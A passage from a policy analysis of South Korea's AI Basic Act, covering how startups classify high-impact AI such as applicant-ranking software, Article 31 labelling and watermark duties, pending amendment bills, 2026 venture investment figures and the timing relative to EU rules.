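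On 22 January 2026, the ministry released the guideline that explains the test, and it adopted a revised version a week later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT adopted guideline on standards and examples*.

### Step one: the listed fields

The Act's ten fields include energy, drinking water, health care, hiring, lending and the assessment of pupils. Whether a product falls within one of them depends on how the AI is used, whatever the company's industry. Lee gives the example of a car parts maker that screens job applicants with AI, which falls under hiring even though car parts are not on the list. By the same logic, a medical startup that uses AI only to write its advertisements is not using it in the health care field.

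Under the ministry's interpretation, the car-parts maker is only a user, so the startup that sold it the software has to classify the product.

Many startups can stop at this step. A translation app for tourists, for example, falls under none of the ten fields. One clause is harder to apply because its list of examples is open-ended. It covers judgments that seriously affect a person's rights or duties, "such as hiring and loan decisions". Lee thinks it could also cover performance reviews, promotions and insurance underwriting, in which an insurer decides whether to accept a customer.

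안 reports that a bill from the lawmaker Jeon Jong-deok and ten colleagues would expand the high-impact category to expressly include AI that strongly influences job placement, task allocation and personnel management. Its sponsors evidently think the current wording is not enough, so a startup whose software recommends employees for promotion cannot be sure of its answer even at the first step.

### Step two: how serious the effect is

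At the second step, a company considers how widely, how severely and how often the AI could harm people, what a malfunction would do, and how far a person is really involved. *AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)* (2025), by the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee, explains how these factors fit together under the September 2025 draft guideline. Companies were to weigh how essential the affected rights are and how much the AI raises the risk to them.

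The draft encouraged companies to measure risks but not to rely entirely on the figures. Companies also had to consider the system's benefits and "social acceptability". A founder can estimate an error rate but has no obvious way to measure social acceptability. The test ends in an overall judgment, so two careful companies could classify similar products differently.

Some cases are clear, and 비즈한국's *World's First 'AI Framework Act' Goes Into Full Effect*, from January 2026, gives the example of a self-driving car at Level 4 or above, which needs no human intervention. It also describes a dispute about nearly all other cases. Some people thought AI should count as high-impact only when no human is involved in the final decision, while others wanted to include every algorithm that could infringe basic rights. The first view would exclude most hiring software on sale today if a manager approves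 the result. The ministry's interpretation is closer to that view, but the guideline's wording is less favorable to companies than it first appears.

### A typing checker and a ranking tool

Lee explains the test with the example of a startup that sells employers two tools. One corrects typing errors in CVs, and the other scores and ranks applicants. Both are used in hiring, so both pass the first step.

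The second step rules out the typing tool. It may handle thousands of CVs, but a malfunction produces a misspelled word or an odd correction that a recruiter can see, and someone still reads the CV and judges the applicant. The startup would have to reassess the typing tool if it began feeding the number of errors in each CV into the ranking tool, because the typing tool would then influence who gets an interview.

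The ranking tool has a much larger effect. If 500 people apply for a job and the employer interviews the top 20, the software has in effect rejected the other 480, perhaps without anyone opening their applications. A fault that marked down applicants with career breaks would recur at every employer using the tool, and the applicants could not notice it.

Lee doubts it would be enough for the startup to argue that a person makes the final decision because a manager approves the list of 20. If the manager simply copies the ranking, their approval does little to make the effect less serious. A screen with only an "approve" button could even hurt the company's case by leaving a record that the manager's involvement was a formality.

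This reading fits the guideline's reference to real human involvement. Kang Ji-won, the Bae, Kim & Lee lawyer, took a similar view at the November seminar covered by ZDNet Korea, saying that when staff consult an AI score, the company has to examine how much the score influenced the result. But Lee and Kang are private lawyers, and the ministry may be more lenient.

The startup would have a better argument if recruiters read some of the low-ranked applications, sometimes overruled the software and recorded why. It can design the product to encourage this and require it in contracts, but it cannot easily check whether a client reviews every file or approves the list in ten seconds. It would be safest to classify the tool by how its least careful clients are likely to use it.

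Whatever the startup concludes, it needs a record of its reasons. *How to Screen for High-Impact AI in Korea* (2026), an online guide, suggests noting who is affected, how severe and likely any harm is, and whether it could be reversed. It also recommends attaching test results, contracts, the reviewer's name, and the date. The record for the typing tool might be about a page long.

### Asking the ministry to decide

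A startup that still cannot decide may file a confirmation request. Under the ministry's guideline on Article 34, a company that already considers its product high-impact can skip the request and carry out the duties.

If the limits that CCIA described in the draft Decree still apply, the ministry can take up to 60 days to reply. A startup that wants its answer before a launch on 1 March 2027 should apply by 31 December 2026. The product's design also has to be nearly finished by then, since the ministry can hardly judge human involvement in a product that has no approval screen yet.

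If the startup launches while it waits for the ministry's answer, and the ministry then decides that the product is high-impact, the startup will have been selling it without the required safety measures. CCIA asked for protection in this situation, which suggests that the draft rules offered none. A cautious startup might prepare all the Article 34 documents before the answer arrives, but that removes much of the benefit of asking.

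The ministry does not appear to have published how many requests it has received or how it decided them. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether the procedure works. If the ministry released short, anonymous summaries of its decisions, the next hiring startup could compare its product with earlier ones and might not need to file a request.

### The work that follows a positive answer

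If the ranking tool is high-impact, the startup must tell its clients so in advance and take the safety measures in Article 34. The guideline gives it some flexibility in how to do this.

| Task | What the guideline allows or expects |
|---|---|
| Managing risks | Existing staff can do the work, preferably independently of the development team |
| Explaining results | A detailed explanation for results that seriously affect users' rights, and a general description of the system for minor ones |
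| Protecting users | A way to object or ask for an explanation, answered by a human expert's review or an account based on the system's logs |
| Human oversight | Constant or occasional intervention, depending on the risk; nobody has to watch the system 24 hours a day |
| Keeping records | The company can adapt the standard form or refer to documents it already has |

Under the ministry's reading, "users" here means employers, so rejected applicants have no right to use the objection procedure.

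The guideline includes a blank form of about 17 pages, a self-check list and a sample document for hiring. The ranking startup can work directly from that sample, but a lending or medical startup has to adapt it to its own field.

A startup that resells another firm's finished ranking tool can rely on the developer's safety measures. Lee advises such companies to get a contractual right to the developer's classification and supporting documents, because they must be able to prove that the developer took those measures.

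A startup that builds its ranking tool on a general language model does not get this relief, because the guideline treats it as a developer. This is already close to what the FKI requested in October 2026, and it means the startup has to outline training data that perhaps only the model's supplier knows.

The guideline is more practical about open-source models, which their makers let others download and adapt. A company using one can check for known weaknesses, test how the model responds to different inputs, and add filters where it performs badly. It should also have a plan for switching to another model if necessary. This is still a lot of work for a small team, but it does not require information the team cannot get.

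There seems to be no public estimate of what this costs a single company. Staff time is probably the largest cost, since the guideline does not require new specialists or a separate department. In November 2025 the government planned to help pay for testing, certification and impact assessments, and to offer expert advice on high-impact duties, according to The Asia Business Daily. The advice could shorten the work, but the startup's staff would still have to write and update the plans.

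### The missing notices

The ministry released a draft notice on high-impact duties for comment in March 2026, and another on the safety of high-performance AI in July. The Busan Ilbo reported that the ministry had issued neither final notice by 29 October, when the FKI complained about the delay. As a result, according to the newspaper, companies cannot know what to prepare. Both notices were apparently still outstanding in early December.

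That claim is too strong for the high-impact duties. The Decree and the guideline already describe them, and the Act only lets the ministry recommend that companies follow the notice. The guideline also quotes an article, apparently from the draft notice, that requires companies to review their risk plans regularly, update them and keep track of the changes.

Even so, a startup that writes its plans now may have to revise them when the final notice appears, which gives small teams a sensible reason to wait, especially during the grace period. The delay to the notice on high-performance AI matters much less to startups, because that class covers only the largest models.

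### Drug research, insurance and in-house AI

The guidance exempts AI used as a research and development tool from the high-impact duties. The FKI says drug companies still cannot tell whether this covers software that looks for promising new drugs or predicts whether a substance is toxic. It wants the ministry to list research data analysis and toxicity prediction at the preclinical stage, before tests on people, as examples of AI that is not high-impact. It also wants a single contact point where companies can get the views of both the health ministry and the drug safety ministry.

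The case for exempting AI used to search for new drugs is strong, because a poor suggestion normally has to pass many laboratory tests before it could reach a patient. Toxicity prediction needs more care, because a wrong result might waste money if scientists test the substance again, but could endanger trial volunteers if a company used the software instead of a safety test. The FKI's preclinical limit reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, since preclinical results help decide which substances go on to human trials.

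Kang said at the November seminar that it was also unclear whether the clause that names loan decisions covers setting insurance premiums or automatically buying and selling shares, and how it applies to personnel work other than hiring. Kang wanted the law to define its scope so that companies could predict whether a product counts as high-impact AI, but was not asking for all of these uses to count.

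The distinctions can be fine in insurance. Lee thinks an AI system that decides whether to accept a customer could count as high-impact, while Kang considers it unclear whether a system that sets the premium would. Yet an insurer can turn a customer away just as effectively by setting a premium they can't afford.

In Kang's case of a lender that uses its own AI, loan decisions are clearly on the list, but the lender may not be an operator. If it is not, classifying the system correctly does not change its duties.

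### What clearer guidance could settle

In September 2026 the ministry began revising its guidelines on identifying high-impact AI and on operators' duties, according to the Seoul Shinmun's *“AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026). It is aiming for January 2027, or the first half of the year at the latest, and hopes to reduce confusion in fields such as medicine and transport. A second Seoul Shinmun report says the revision should also clarify the duties to manage risks and protect users.

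The grace period may end on 22 January 2027. If the ministry then began enforcing the Act but did not finish revising its guidelines until June, companies could face investigations under the old ones for months. 최 reported that the National Information Society Agency, which is responsible for the classification guideline, has few people to spare for the revision.

The ministry could still clear up much of the uncertainty by publishing new examples. It could say whether drug research tools and insurance pricing count as high-impact, and describe the kind of human review that keeps a hiring tool from counting. That would answer many of the questions companies bring to the support desk, about a quarter of which concern high-impact AI. A court could later disagree with the ministry, but a startup planning next month's launch mainly needs to know how the ministry will treat its product.

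Seon Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, told the Electronic Times that people can reach different conclusions about what counts as a "serious effect", depending on their point of view. Because the phrase helps determine who has duties, Seon argues that the criteria should be in the Act or a binding regulation rather than in a ministry notice, so that companies can predict how the criteria will apply.

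Defining "serious effect" in the Act would help companies most in court, where a guideline offers little protection. However, the Assembly could not amend the Act as quickly as the ministry revised its guideline, which it did after a week. The Enforcement Decree looks like a reasonable compromise because it is binding and the government can change it without a vote in the Assembly, although lawmakers might first have to authorise the government to define the term there.

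Other doubts come from the Act's wording. A guideline can state that a lender using its own AI is an operator, but the lender could still go to court and argue that it provides only loans. Guidance also cannot settle which other decisions "such as hiring and loan decisions" covers. The government could add insurance pricing to the list by decree, but it probably could not exclude by decree a type of decision that the Act's open wording already covers. An amendment would settle these points more reliably.

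The ranking tool would remain hard to classify even under a tighter definition, as long as its status depended on how managers use the results. The Assembly could remove that doubt by making all software that scores job applicants high-impact, whoever approves the final list. Hiring startups would then know whether their product was high-impact before writing any code, but those whose clients review applications carefully would take on duties they may now avoid.

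## How AI-made content must be labelled, and by whom

Article 31 applies to any startup that offers a product built on generative AI, even one that only draws cartoons. It therefore covers far more firms than the high-impact rules, although only 16 of the 101 startups in Startup Alliance's survey named labelling as the most restrictive part of the Act. Most of the work is easy, but it gets harder once a picture or video leaves the service that made it, because the startup no longer controls what happens to the label.

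### Three duties in one article

Article 31 requires an advance notice to users, a mark on generated output, and a clearer disclosure for sound, images or video that people could mistake for real. Shin & Kim's *The AI Basic Act and the Content Industry* (2026) explains how firms can carry out each duty, with examples from the ministry's transparency guideline. An offline service, for instance, can give advance notice by putting up a sign.

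For ordinary output, the Enforcement Decree lets the firm choose between a mark that people can notice, such as a logo in the corner of a picture, and one that only software can read.

Machine-readable marks include metadata and invisible watermarks. Metadata is information stored in a file alongside the content, like the date and camera model in a phone photo. An invisible watermark is a pattern that software adds to the content itself by changing the pixels or sound too slightly for anyone to notice. A matching program can detect the pattern later.

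A firm that chooses a machine-readable mark must also tell the user at least once, in words or sound, that AI made the output. The mark may help a platform or an investigator who checks the file, but people looking at the picture can't see it, so the notice is for them.

Firms don't have this choice with realistic fakes, which always need a disclosure that people can perceive. A realistic fake video normally needs a logo or similar mark throughout. The firm must also consider its main users' age, physical abilities and social circumstances, so an app for young children probably couldn't rely on small print.

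Firms must clearly label deepfakes, but for artistic or creative works they may place the disclosure before or after the main content, or use a non-visible method, so that it doesn't spoil the viewing. The Asia Business Daily's *When and How Should AI-Generated Content Be Labeled* is therefore slightly too strict when it describes clear labelling of deepfakes as mandatory "without exception".

The Decree's exception for obvious uses of AI covers services whose name or screen shows that they use AI, and the ministry can add exceptions by notice. Jung Jooyeon's *AI기본법 '표시의무', 현장은 무엇을 고민하는가* (2026), a Startup Alliance paper published in April, reports that companies struggle to find examples of how these exceptions apply. A chatbot called "AI Tutor" looks exempt from the advance notice, but a founder who isn't sure will probably add one anyway, since it takes one line of text.

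### Inside the service and outside it

The guideline is fairly lenient while the output stays inside the service. A game can put "AI" in a character's name or in its first line of dialogue. An app that helps people draft documents can display a logo and give a notice before use instead of labelling each document.

If users can download or share the output, the file itself needs a mark, even if one already appeared on screen. The marking options depend on the type of file.

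| Exported file | Mark that people can notice | Machine-readable mark |
|---|---|---|
| Text document | A statement in the header | Metadata |
| Image | A logo in the picture | Invisible watermark or metadata |
| Video | A logo, or a notice at the start | Invisible watermark or metadata |
| Audio | A short spoken statement at the start | Audio watermark or metadata |

A firm that relies on the machine-readable mark must notify the user when they download the file. For computer code, the firm can put the statement in the project description or in comments in the code.

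### Press reports of a different law

On 12 January 2026, Jie reported that all AI-generated images, video and audio needed both a visible label and a machine-readable watermark. The rules that took effect ten days later require only one of the two for ordinary output, and a machine-readable watermark must come with the notice.

Other reports were wrong or unclear in different ways. Shein (2026), in *South Korea Passes ‘World’s First’ Law to Label AI-Generated Content*, wrote that all AI-generated text, images, sound and video must include invisible watermarks, with visible labels for realistic deepfakes. Ynetnews reported that products and services using generative AI needed clear labels, but described output rules only for material that is hard to tell from reality. A founder could not have learned from all three reports which mark an AI-generated cartoon needed.

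Such mistakes were easy to make because the government spread the rules across the Act, the Decree and the guideline. The Act requires a mark but doesn't distinguish visible marks from invisible ones. The Decree, which was still a draft when Jie wrote, sets out the choice between them, and the guideline contains the instructions for exported files. In September 2026, a legal source told the Electronic Times that the lack of a distinction in the Act was still causing confusion.

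Some cautious firms may do what Jie described. Jung Jooyeon writes that companies may add a visible mark to be safe, because it's uncertain whether metadata alone satisfies the law. The Decree is clearer than that suggests, since it accepts metadata together with a notice. The Electronic Times reports complaints that the extra notice makes invisible watermarks impractical. For an app with its own download button, adding one sentence beside the button seems a small burden. The complaint is stronger for a firm that sends files straight into a customer's software and has no screen to show the notice on.

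### An image app built on another company's model

The five-person image-generator startup described earlier pays to use another company's model through an online interface. Its users make pictures for blogs and birthday cards.

The startup has to tell users that the app uses generative AI before they make a picture, and the sign-up screen is a convenient place to do so. As long as the pictures stay inside the app, a clear "AI-generated" label on the screen is enough.

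When a user downloads a birthday card with a cartoon, the startup can stamp a small logo on the picture. If it thinks users would dislike the logo, it can instead record the picture's origin in the metadata and show "AI made this image" beside the download button. Neither option should take an engineer long, and the startup doesn't need help from the model's developer.

A realistic AI-generated picture of a flooded street in Seoul needs a visible mark. A startup that runs a general image generator doesn't know in advance what its users will ask for. It could sort the pictures by how real they look, using software that will sometimes be wrong, or it could put a visible mark on all of them. A small team will probably mark everything. The option to use an invisible mark is therefore most useful to apps that make only icons or cartoons, and much less useful to general image generators.

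A startup that uses a developer's image model through an online interface cannot change the model, so only the developer can build a watermark into the way it generates pictures. The startup can still add a watermark to the finished picture with separate software. If the developer embeds a watermark, the startup has to check that its own resizing and file conversion don't destroy it. The startup may also depend on the developer for the program that detects the watermark.

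### Marks that disappear

A user can crop out the logo after downloading the content. Shin & Kim note that the Act provides no basis for penalising anyone except AI business operators for removing a mark.

Startups raised this problem with the ministry in April 2025. One representative gave the example of a startup that supplies AI video editing to a film company. The startup feared it "would still be held fully liable" if the film company removed the watermark, according to the Asia Business Daily.

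The ministry's later guidance confirms half of that complaint. Shin & Kim describe its example of a film company using AI software to make actors look younger. The software's developer and the firm that offers it to film-makers both have transparency duties. The film company has none because it is a user, and the streaming platform that shows the film has none either. The audience may therefore never learn that AI changed an actor's face, even if every company obeys the law.

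The fear of liability is less convincing, because the duty applies when an operator provides the output. A startup that delivered a properly marked file has a good argument that it complied with Article 31. Jung Jooyeon asks whether the ministry should judge compliance at the time of delivery, since the startup cannot control later copying. If the ministry agrees, it could say so in the guideline.

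Some types of mark are lost more easily than others. A statement in a document's header doesn't carry over when someone copies a paragraph into another website. A screenshot doesn't keep the original image's metadata because it is a new file. An invisible watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot because it is hidden in the image itself, although cropping and heavy compression can still damage it.

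Deliberate removal is harder to prevent. Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner, computer scientists at Canada's University of Waterloo, built a tool that attacks image watermarks without knowing how they were made. In *UnMarker* (2025), they report that it cut the best detection rate to 43%, even for watermarks that alter the structure of the image. Invisible watermarks can therefore help identify pictures that people share carelessly, but they are weak protection against someone who makes a fake to deceive.

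Metadata can also be lost in ordinary work when a startup combines tools. It might generate a picture with a proprietary model, enlarge it with open-source software and add text in a third program, any of which could drop the metadata. Jie quotes a project lead at a mid-sized AI firm who supported the aim of watermarking but said "no one knows how to apply this consistently across platforms and file types". Common standards such as C2PA, which uses metadata to record how a file was made and edited, may help. Jung Jooyeon doesn't want the government to require or recommend a particular standard, because adopting it could cost startups more than adding a simple visible mark.

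The guideline is awkward to apply to games. At a seminar in August 2026, game companies asked whether they had to label screenshots and recordings that contained AI-made elements. Jeong Ho-seon, a lawyer at Hwawoo, replied that perfect real-time watermarking was close to impossible because a game combines so many pieces, and that marking every screenshot would be excessive. iNews24's *AI로 만든 게임 스샷도 워터마크 표시하나요?* (2026) reports that Jeong advised companies to give a general notice on the loading screen or in the terms of use and to keep internal records of how the game uses AI. This is sensible for a screenshot that includes an AI-drawn tree, but the guideline requires a mark on exported output even when the service has already given notice. A small studio that follows Jeong's advice is therefore relying on a lawyer's opinion.

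Some lawmakers want to make marks harder to remove. In May 2026, Kim Dai-sik and nine other members of the conservative People Power Party introduced a bill that would require firms to embed codes, letters or symbols in the output itself. Jung Min-ho (2026) reports in *Korean bill seeks strict watermark mandate on AI-generated content* that the bill would also make it a crime to damage, forge or alter a mark, with a maximum penalty of two years' imprisonment or a 20-million-won fine.

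The bill's sponsors were responding to services that put a label only on their own screens. The guideline already tells firms to mark exported files, but a statutory duty would be more secure. The penalty for tampering would also address the video startup's complaint, since the film company could no longer freely remove the mark. The penalty would need limits, though, because people also crop pictures for innocent reasons.

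### How much AI makes something AI-made

A startup also has to know which output needs a mark. Jung Jooyeon asks whether one is needed for a document that a person writes and AI corrects, or for a picture in which AI supplies only the background. Other unclear cases include software that transcribes speech, reads books aloud to blind people or translates. These tools mostly change the form of existing material, which Jung regards as different from imitating someone's voice to invent a statement. Large companies want a narrower definition of generative AI for a related reason.

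Jung proposes matching the strength of the label to the risk. Deepfakes of real people, false information about elections or finance, and fraudulent content would need strong labels. Spelling correction, short marketing texts, camera filters and some public-interest services could have lighter duties or none. Jung also warns of "warning fatigue", in which people who see AI labels everywhere may stop noticing the ones on dangerous fakes. Jung presents this as a possibility and offers no experiment to support it.

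The general idea is sound, but some of the proposed exemptions are doubtful. One is for AI care calls, automated phone calls that check on people who may need help. An older person living alone may well believe the caller is human, so a short spoken notice would be useful.

Kim Woo-young of the Democratic Party and 16 other lawmakers introduced a bill on 8 July 2026 that takes up part of this argument. According to 안, it would exempt output from labelling if AI gave only simple editing help, such as correcting colours or generating a background. Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending AI Basic Act including provisions on AI labelling exemptions* (2026) lists the bill as under deliberation, with exemptions that also cover cultural products. The exemption is easy to justify for colour correction. But a generated background can mislead people badly, for example by placing a politician at a protest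 they never attended, so the exemption should not cover realistic fakes.

### Whether labels put customers off

A visible mark may make some AI products harder to sell. A shop that pays for product photographs will not want a logo across them, and it might choose a foreign tool that does not comply with the Korean rules. Jung Jooyeon's paper describes the burden on companies at length but gives no figures for lost customers or sales, so the size of this effect is unclear.

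The commercial effect of labelling should vary a good deal between products. People who open an image generator already know that AI makes the pictures, so a notice is unlikely to surprise them. The risk is greater for startups whose customers want realistic images for advertisements, because those startups can't switch to an invisible mark. If all their competitors followed the same rule, a label would move few customers from one firm to another. Uneven enforcement against foreign services would therefore hurt these startups more than the label itself.

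### The bill to divide the work

Ahn Cheol-soo, a People Power Party lawmaker, has proposed a bill that would divide the labelling duty between developers, who would mark AI output in a machine-readable way, and deployers, who would mark it in a way users can recognise.

안 dates the bill to 26 July 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending AI Basic Act including provisions on differentiated generative artificial intelligence* (2026) lists what appears to be the same bill, but gives its introduction date as 27 July and its status as under deliberation. A National Assembly committee was still examining the proposal in late September, according to the Electronic Times.

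The main argument for the bill is that it is more efficient for a developer to build one watermark into a model used by thousands of apps than for each app to add its own. The legal source quoted by the Electronic Times wants to go further and give the marking duty to developers instead of deployers, because developers can apply invisible watermarks. That overlooks the user of the image app, who still needs a visible mark or notice. Ahn's division covers both invisible watermarks and visible marks or notices.

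It might not reduce the image startup's work. The startup can currently export a cartoon with metadata and a notice beside the download button. If the Assembly interpreted "a way users can recognise" as a mark on the picture, the startup would have to stamp a logo on every cartoon. The committee could avoid this by stating that a notice at download is enough for ordinary output.

Startups also disagree about who should have to label AI-made content. Those at the April 2025 meeting wanted the duty to fall on the service provider closest to the end user. That suits a startup that sells editing tools to film companies but gives more work to one that runs an app for the public. Jung Jooyeon prefers to start with the firm that deals directly with users while taking the developer's role into account, which is fairly close to Ahn's bill.

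The proposal also resembles European law. According to the German law firm Gleiss Lutz, the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative systems to mark output in a machine-readable format and gives deployers separate duties for deepfakes. But the European categories don't match the Korean ones. BSI, the British standards organisation, notes that the marking duty also covers systems built on general-purpose AI. A Korean startup that sells its image app in Europe might therefore have to add the machine-readable mark itself, even if Ahn's bill removed that duty in Korea.

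The strongest practical objection is that many developers are foreign. The Act covers foreign companies that serve Korean users, but the ministry would struggle to make a small developer abroad add a watermark. Large suppliers are less of a problem. The EU's transparency duties began in August 2026, so a developer that sells there already has reason to mark its output. Supplying the same mark in South Korea should cost it little.

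Open-source models are a harder case because a startup can download one, run it on its own computers and often remove the step that adds the watermark. The developer may be a university group that doesn't know the startup exists. The bill would work better if a firm that removed or disabled a model's watermark had to replace it, and a firm that used a model without one had to add metadata itself. This would give some startups back a task the bill was meant to take from them, but they can add metadata even though they can't build a watermark into somebody else's model.

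## Has the law slowed startups down?

South Korean startups as a group did not slump in 2026. Venture investment reached a record, and complaints late in the year were still mostly about unclear rules. It is harder to tell whether the Act delayed particular products, because investment totals don't show delays and the government held back most enforcement all year.

### What people predicted

In December 2025 The Korea Times quoted several unnamed people in the industry. One official said that some companies might have to change or suspend services abruptly after 22 January, and that strict rules would give firms more reason to launch abroad than at home. Industry watchers thought regulatory pressure was one reason more Korean AI startups were considering Japan, which relies on a softer, voluntary approach. An official at an AI content company feared that customers would turn away from anything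 labelled AI-generated, even if hundreds of people had worked on it.

Soon after the Act took effect, Stanford University research scholar Charles Mok predicted that some new services would "inevitably face uncertain delays" because the ministry could take up to 60 days to confirm whether a product was high-impact AI (*South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law*, 2026).

| Prediction | Who made it | What would confirm it |
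|---|---|---|
| Suspended services | An industry official | A company withdrawing a service and citing the Act |
| Launches abroad first | The same official | Products that reach Korean users later than foreign ones because of the Act |
| Moves to Japan | Industry watchers | Startups that moved and name the Act as a reason |
| Lost customers | An AI content company | Sales before and after labelling |
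| Delayed launches | Mok | Launch dates that slipped during a ministry review |

None of these predictions came with a named company, and it is unclear how many came true. The Korea Herald's report of paused launches is better evidence because it described delays that had already happened, but its sources were anonymous too.

Forced suspensions were unlikely during the grace period the ministry had already announced. A cautious company might still have switched off a feature voluntarily, and outsiders would probably not have noticed.

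A startup that moved to Japan but kept its Korean customers would still be subject to the Act, because the law covers conduct abroad that affects Korean users. Launching in Japan first does postpone the duties, but a startup might do that for commercial reasons anyway. Mok's "inevitably" is also too strong, since only firms that choose to request confirmation face that wait.

The heaviest duties may also have applied to very few products. In January 2026 KoreaTechDesk reported that only Level 4 self-driving vehicles then met the threshold for high-impact AI. If the ministry kept to that reading, most startups only had to deal with notices and labels. Some lawyers think software that ranks job applicants could also qualify, in which case the duties would affect more firms.

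A new survey of startups would help settle whether the law has slowed them down. In its July 2026 assessment of the Act, the Stimson Center still cited Startup Alliance's 98% figure, which dates from before the law took effect and measured startups' readiness rather than any delays to their work.

### Record investment, with a weaker third quarter

Investors put 12.62 trillion won (about $8.4 billion) into South Korean venture companies from January to September 2026, 28.4% more than a year earlier. The previous record for those months was 10.87 trillion won in 2021 (부, 2026, *올해 벤처투자 12.6조원…역대 최대 실적*). Companies up to three years old received 47.6% more than a year earlier.

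The growth came early in the year. Investment rose by 54.3% to 8.87 trillion won in the first half, according to *“벤처 호황기마저 제쳤다”…상반기 신규 벤처투자 8.9조 '역대 최대'* (성, 2026). Subtracting this from the nine-month total gives third-quarter investment, and the 2025 figures can be calculated from the growth rates.

| Period | 2025, trillion won | 2026, trillion won | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June | 5.75 | 8.87 | +54.3% |
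| July–September | 4.09 | 3.76 | about −8% |
| January–September | 9.83 | 12.62 | +28.4% |

A separate count in Edaily's *“벤처투자 10조 넘었다더니”…알고 보니 2조는 착시* (2026) also shows lower venture investment in the third quarter than a year earlier. The article calls about 2 trillion won of its 10-trillion-won total an illusion, linked to existing shares. When an investor buys existing shares, the money goes to the previous shareholder, not the startup.

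The Act imposed the same duties in the strong first half and the weak third quarter, so neither result should be attributed to it.

The totals also cover much more than the firms the Act regulates. More than half of the increase came from two manufacturing categories, information and communications technology (ICT) and electrical goods and machinery. *3분기 벤처투자 '역대 최대' 12.6조…AI 겨냥한 반도체·로봇에 뭉칫돈* (김, 2026) reports that the SMEs ministry attributed the growth to large deals in chips, robotics and advanced manufacturing. A company that designs AI chips benefits from the AI boom but may have no users to notify or images to label. The ICT services category, at 2.51 trillion won, probably better represents the startups that complained, but it also includes firms that don't work on AI.

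Even a funding figure for AI startups alone would not show whether the Act had slowed investment. Suppose their funding grew by 28% with the Act but would have grown by 35% without it. The Act would have cost them a good deal of investment, even though the total was still a record. Public money makes the Act's effect harder to isolate, because state-backed investors put 53.1% more into venture funds than a year earlier, and the government also announced a fund of 763.2 billion won for technology companies, including AI firms.

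Investment in games companies fell by 62.5%, but the Act may not be the cause. Although the industry had worried about AI labels, investors were also moving money into AI hardware, which could explain the fall by itself.

Startups may also have delayed products in 2026 because they lacked money, rather than because of the Act. On the day the SMEs ministry announced the record, the Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry published a survey in which 60.7% of venture firms had postponed or cut investment in equipment, research or hiring because of funding problems. About 40% had given up trying to raise money, according to an Electronic Times editorial.

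Researchers could instead compare how long startups that sell applicant-ranking software and startups that sell simpler hiring tools took to launch products before and after January 2026. If launches took three months longer for ranking software and one month longer for the simpler tools, the extra two months could be an effect of the Act. The sample would be small, and firms might have started slowing down before January, but this comparison would be much more informative than the investment total.

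### Why a year without fines is a weak test

During the grace period, a startup could launch without the required paperwork and probably face no penalty. A good year for startups therefore does not show that the law is harmless, because many firms may not have complied with it yet.

For the same reason, a low number of fines, orders or investigations in 2026 could not show that companies were complying or that the rules were easy to follow.

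The year does provide some evidence about uncertainty, which doesn't depend on fines. Edaily reported after six months that the industry was still raising the criteria for high-impact AI as an issue. At the November seminar covered by ZDNet Korea, Kang Ji-won urged companies to check risks from the planning stage, not only just before launch. The advice is sensible, but a company that follows it does some of the work before it knows whether its product will sell.

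Extending the grace period by a year would mean another year in which nobody could observe the Act under normal enforcement.

### How Europe's delay changed the argument about going first

When the Act took effect, Startup Alliance's co-head Lim Jung-wook asked, "Why do we have to be the first to do this?" The EU's rules for high-risk AI were then due in August 2026, so South Korea seemed to be about six months ahead. Over the summer the EU postponed those rules through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수"* (이 and 남, 2026) gives the new dates.

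| Rules | South Korea | EU | Korean lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices and labels | 22 January 2026 | 2 August 2026 | About 6 months |
| Stand-alone high-risk AI, such as hiring software | 22 January 2026 | 2 December 2027 | About 22 months |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 22 January 2026 | 2 August 2028 | About 30 months |

Lim's objection is now weaker for the labeling rules, because Korean firms can look at European practice, but it is much stronger for high-impact AI. A startup with a hiring product will have to work out its duties almost two years before European competitors must meet theirs at home.

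The gap in enforcement is smaller. If Korean fines begin in January 2027, they will come about ten months before the EU's rules for stand-alone systems take effect. If the ministry extended the grace period by a year, fines would begin slightly after the EU rules take effect. The Stimson Center says delays in Europe were one reason for the grace period.

Mok argues more broadly that a country that regulates first cannot learn from anyone else's mistakes. His example is a South Korean law that made websites and online game operators check users' real names. In 2011 hackers stole many of the resulting databases and exposed the personal data of millions of people, and in 2012 the Constitutional Court struck down the requirement.

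The comparison with the real-name rule is only partly convincing. That rule did harm by making companies collect sensitive data, whereas the AI Basic Act mostly requires notices, labels and documents. But in both cases, lawmakers had no earlier example from which they could have learned about side effects.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. The report concerns the most capable general-purpose systems, so it doesn't directly justify duties on a startup's loan software. The Act looks less entrenched than Mok's example might suggest. An official at the Assembly told 안 that the amendment bills filed over the summer reflected needs that had come up in practice.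 Frequent amendments would make the law easier to correct, but startups would have to keep rereading it.

### What a Korean firm selling in Europe has to do

Korean startups that offer chatbots or image generators in Europe have had to meet the EU's transparency rules since August, though systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks. Breaches can bring fines of up to 3% of revenue, and Korea's grace period does not cover them. From 2 December, the EU also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

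The applicant-ranking startup has more time, because it can sell in Europe without meeting the high-risk rules until December 2027. Its Korean risk plans and records should serve as a first draft of some of the documents those rules require. The law firm Hwawoo warns companies that the EU has postponed the deadline but kept the requirements, and advises them to use the time to classify their systems and organise their documents.

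Experts differ on how much extra work this involves. Choi Kyung-jin, a law professor at Gachon University, expects little immediate effect because Korean companies have long been thinking about these issues. Park Jung-ho, an executive at the Korean company NewenAI, expects the burden to grow for firms preparing to expand abroad. Both could be right, since Choi is speaking about the Korean market as a whole and most startups don't sell in Europe.

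### What compliance might cost

A commonly quoted figure for the cost of compliance in Europe is about €29,300 a year for each high-risk AI system. *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담* (송, 2026) takes it from an opinion article by Lily Haak of the Lexington Institute, a US think tank, who credits the website SQ Magazine.

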